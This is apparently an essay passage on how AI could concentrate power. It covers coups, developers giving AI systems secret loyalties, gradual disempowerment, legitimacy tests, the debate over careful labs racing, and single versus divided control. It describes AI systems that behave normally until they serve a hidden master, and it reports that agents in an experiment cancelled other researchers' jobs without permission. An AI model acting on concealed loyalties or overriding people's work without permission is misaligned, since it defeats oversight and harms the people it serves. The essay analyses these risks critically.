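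They describe three ways AI would make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person, and would no longer have to wonder whether the troops would obey. A developer could also give AI systems secret loyalties. The systems would work normally while the army and government came to depend on them, and would serve the developer only when the coup began. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to systems much stronger than anyone else's, perhaps before outsiders knew such systems existed.

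AI could also help dictators already in power. They usually have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who is good at winning wars is also good at staging coups. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that dictators could avoid this choice by using AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

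China's Zero Trust system looked for corruption by comparing officials' records across many databases. By 2019 it had reportedly caught thousands of officials, but several local governments had stopped using it, partly because it made officials uncomfortable. Officials can resist such monitoring while a ruler still needs them. A ruler who replaced them all with machines would depend instead on whoever trained and maintained them, at least until the machines could do that work too.

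AI also helps a dictator's opponents. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes how AI gives activists ways to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. But protests and scandals mostly bring down rulers by leading soldiers, officials and workers to stop cooperating, so they would be less of a threat to a ruler who no longer needed those people.

### When nobody seizes power

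People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to take part. For example, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

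Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can also get money without taxing many workers. Several Gulf monarchies collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive for decades after a government comes to depend less on its citizens' work. However, Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, teachers and nurses, while a government with enough AI might not need people for those jobs.

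Each step in this process could look sensible. A company that replaced its managers with AI might beat one that didn't, and a ministry might get better results by following AI advice more often. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes like these could also concentrate power. One of her concerns is that checks and balances work at human speed. A court that takes two years to review a policy can't do much about an AI-run agency that changes its policies every week.

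Gradual disempowerment may lack two things that a coup has: a moment when people can refuse to go along with it, and someone to prosecute if it fails. It may not even have a human winner, because the owners of AI companies might be unable to overrule their own systems without losing to competitors. It could also make a coup easier, because people who are no longer needed have little to withhold from someone who attempts one.

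*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because progress in AI depends on enormous investments, new power stations and political permission to build them, and mass unemployment could threaten all three. Voters who were losing their jobs might elect a government that closed data centres. But they would have to act while their votes still controlled the government, and their loss of influence might be hard to recognise until late.

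### Telling a power grab from ordinary success

Companies gain power by selling better products and politicians gain it by winning elections, so people who want to prevent power grabs need a way to distinguish them from legitimate gains. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and why, offers three tests of whether power is legitimate. The first is whether people gained or used the power through a process widely recognised as fair, rather than through fraud, force or evasion of the law. The second is accountability, meaning that elections, courts, a free press or other institutions can check the power. The third is whether its holders act openly.

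Suppose a president wins a fair election and asks parliament to let an AI system run the tax office, the police control rooms and the army's supplies. Everyone agrees that the system is much better at these jobs than the officials it would replace, and parliament approves the contract. But the president has secretly had the developer instruct the system to obey the president over everyone else in an emergency, and the president decides what counts as an emergency.

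The election was fair, but parliament's approval was unfair because its members didn't know what they were approving. The arrangement also fails the test of openness. It fails the test of accountability because a court could order the police to stop obeying the president, but its order would have no effect on the control rooms.

If the president published the instruction and parliament approved it anyway, the process would be fairer and the arrangement open. But the arrangement would still fail on accountability, because nobody could check the president during an emergency. It would do much better if emergency powers ended after thirty days unless parliament renewed them, and if a court could transfer control of the system to someone else. The court would need engineers who could make the transfer and judges who could tell when it was necessary. The system is equally capable in every version,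 and its ability makes no difference to the result.

The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic makes the request. It compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation such seizures used to require. If this worked, AI systems could restore some of the protection that soldiers gave Moscow in 1991. But a company that can train a model to refuse can usually train it to obey, while a general can't easily change a soldier's conscience. Outsiders would therefore need a way to check how the company had trained the model.

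### Should responsible companies race ahead?

Some people in AI think superintelligence is coming anyway, so the most responsible companies should try to build it first. Scott Alexander, the blogger who defended handover, also defended a version of this view in his autumn 2026 post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think companies worried about alignment should stop building more powerful AI, and that their employees should quit, whatever their rivals do.

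Alexander's first choice is a pause that governments and companies all agree to, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But he thinks the first probably won't happen, so he wants to keep a fallback, which he calls Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes how it would work. The careful companies get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

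Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C by citing Alexander's own earlier argument that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this standard because any group that believes it is the good side can decide to build dangerous technology before the bad side does, and most groups believe they are the good side. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race, although he finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful.

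In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he supports bargaining first but doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He considers war evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to give up all its weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

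Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the main problem, which is that a careful company's superintelligence might wipe out humanity even if the company wins. Ukraine's army poses no such threat if Ukraine wins. Pace imagines drug cartels planning to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group planning to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government would have good reason to arrest both groups.

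The disagreement partly depends on how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if a careful company builds it, and a 30% chance if a careless one does. If the careful company has an even chance of winning, then by competing it reduces the overall risk from 30% to 20%. But if competing makes both companies hurry and raises the two risks to 25% and 40%, the overall risk is 32.5%, which is higher than the 30% risk if the careful company had stayed out.

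The plan also needs a long enough lead, but CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is on course to have a lead of less than a month. CA23 grants that the company's success has given it influence over policy and has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices. Those are real benefits of competing, but a month is still too short to solve alignment.

There are also options between racing and giving up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests that a company could pause its work on more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but stay in business. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Alexander's strongest argument is that a global pause may never happen and the world needs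 to be ready for that. Mowshowitz still expects that reasonable calls to stop will improve the chances of both plans.

Even if Plan C worked perfectly, a few companies, or possibly just one, would have decided which values to give the most powerful system in the world and when to release it. Most people would have had no part in choosing those companies and no way to remove them. Alexander could reply that a careless company would consult them even less. That is a reason to prefer that the careful company win, but it doesn't give that company a right to decide everyone else's future.

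### The case for a single controller

Someone could accept all of this and still think one controller would be better than several, because rivals fight. Unequal rivals often have reason to break their deals, and a war between superintelligent systems could be far worse than any earlier war. A single controller would have nobody to fight or race against. It could also plan for everyone at once, as a city does when it builds one sewer system instead of letting each street build its own.

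Some experimental evidence suggests that separate agents waste what they share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group of people with teams in which each person had their own agent. It tested five leading models in 77 scenarios of four kinds, and the teams produced worse results for the group in all four kinds.

In one kind of scenario, four to sixteen researchers needed computing jobs done overnight on a shared budget too small to run them all. A single agent running the model Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of separate agents achieved 30% when its members could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. With another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running some other models cancelled or shrank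 other people's jobs without permission, around four to seven times a night. This usually improved the group's total, but the researchers whose jobs were cut may still have objected.

However, the teams improved greatly without merging into one agent. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own, the teams always did better, even if the leader could only give advice. Leaders told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight, but not sixteen, outperform the single agent. In another scenario, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, clearer instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. The single agent might also have improved with better instructions, so this doesn't prove that teams are superior.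 But the experiments show that separate agents can work together well if they have good rules, and that an adviser can help them without becoming their boss.

The experiments also leave out the main objection to a single ruler. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a good result, and the single agent had no power to change it. A ruler would help decide whose jobs mattered most, and might have interests of its own. A town can have one booking system for its clinic without letting whoever runs the system control the courts and the police.

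A single controller would also commit the whole future to one set of values. *The value of moral diversity* models what might happen if people could bid for resources in space. Most people are "easygoers", who want only things fairly close to home. A few "bodhisattvas" would use distant galaxies to do as much good as possible, and a few "rivals" want those galaxies for something else. In this model, the value of the future depends on the bodhisattvas' share.

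Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, 1 in 10,000 is a rival, and powerholders are a random sample of humanity. Suppose also that distant galaxies are worth nothing if neither group wants them. With 25 powerholders, the future would on average achieve about 0.25% of its possible value, because they would probably include no bodhisattva. With 10,000 powerholders, it would achieve about 43%, and with many more it would level off at 50%.

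Nobody proposes to choose a world ruler at random, and a ruler certain to be a bodhisattva would do better than any of these groups. But people would have to identify that ruler beforehand, and someone willing to seize control of the world may be worse than a random person. The figures also depend on rare people who would trade fairly for what they want, and rivals might prefer to take what they want rather than trade for it.

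The argument that unified control would prevent war is harder to answer. But rivals would have reason to fight for that control, and if the winner will rule forever, each has more reason to attack before another wins. A plan for unified control therefore has to explain how to reach it without the war it is meant to prevent.

People in most countries live in peace with each other partly because the state has much more force than anyone else. The world might need something similar to stop rival AI systems from fighting. But a country can have a single army without giving one person unchecked control of it. In many democracies, the head of government commands the army, the legislature funds it, and courts can rule that an order is illegal.

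That division has always relied partly on soldiers and officials who could refuse illegal orders. If machines replaced them, control of the machines would have to be divided too, so that no single office could instruct, retrain and switch off all of them. Hadshar also suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A parliament with its own system would be more likely to notice what the president's system was doing, unless the same company had secretly made both systems loyal to itself.
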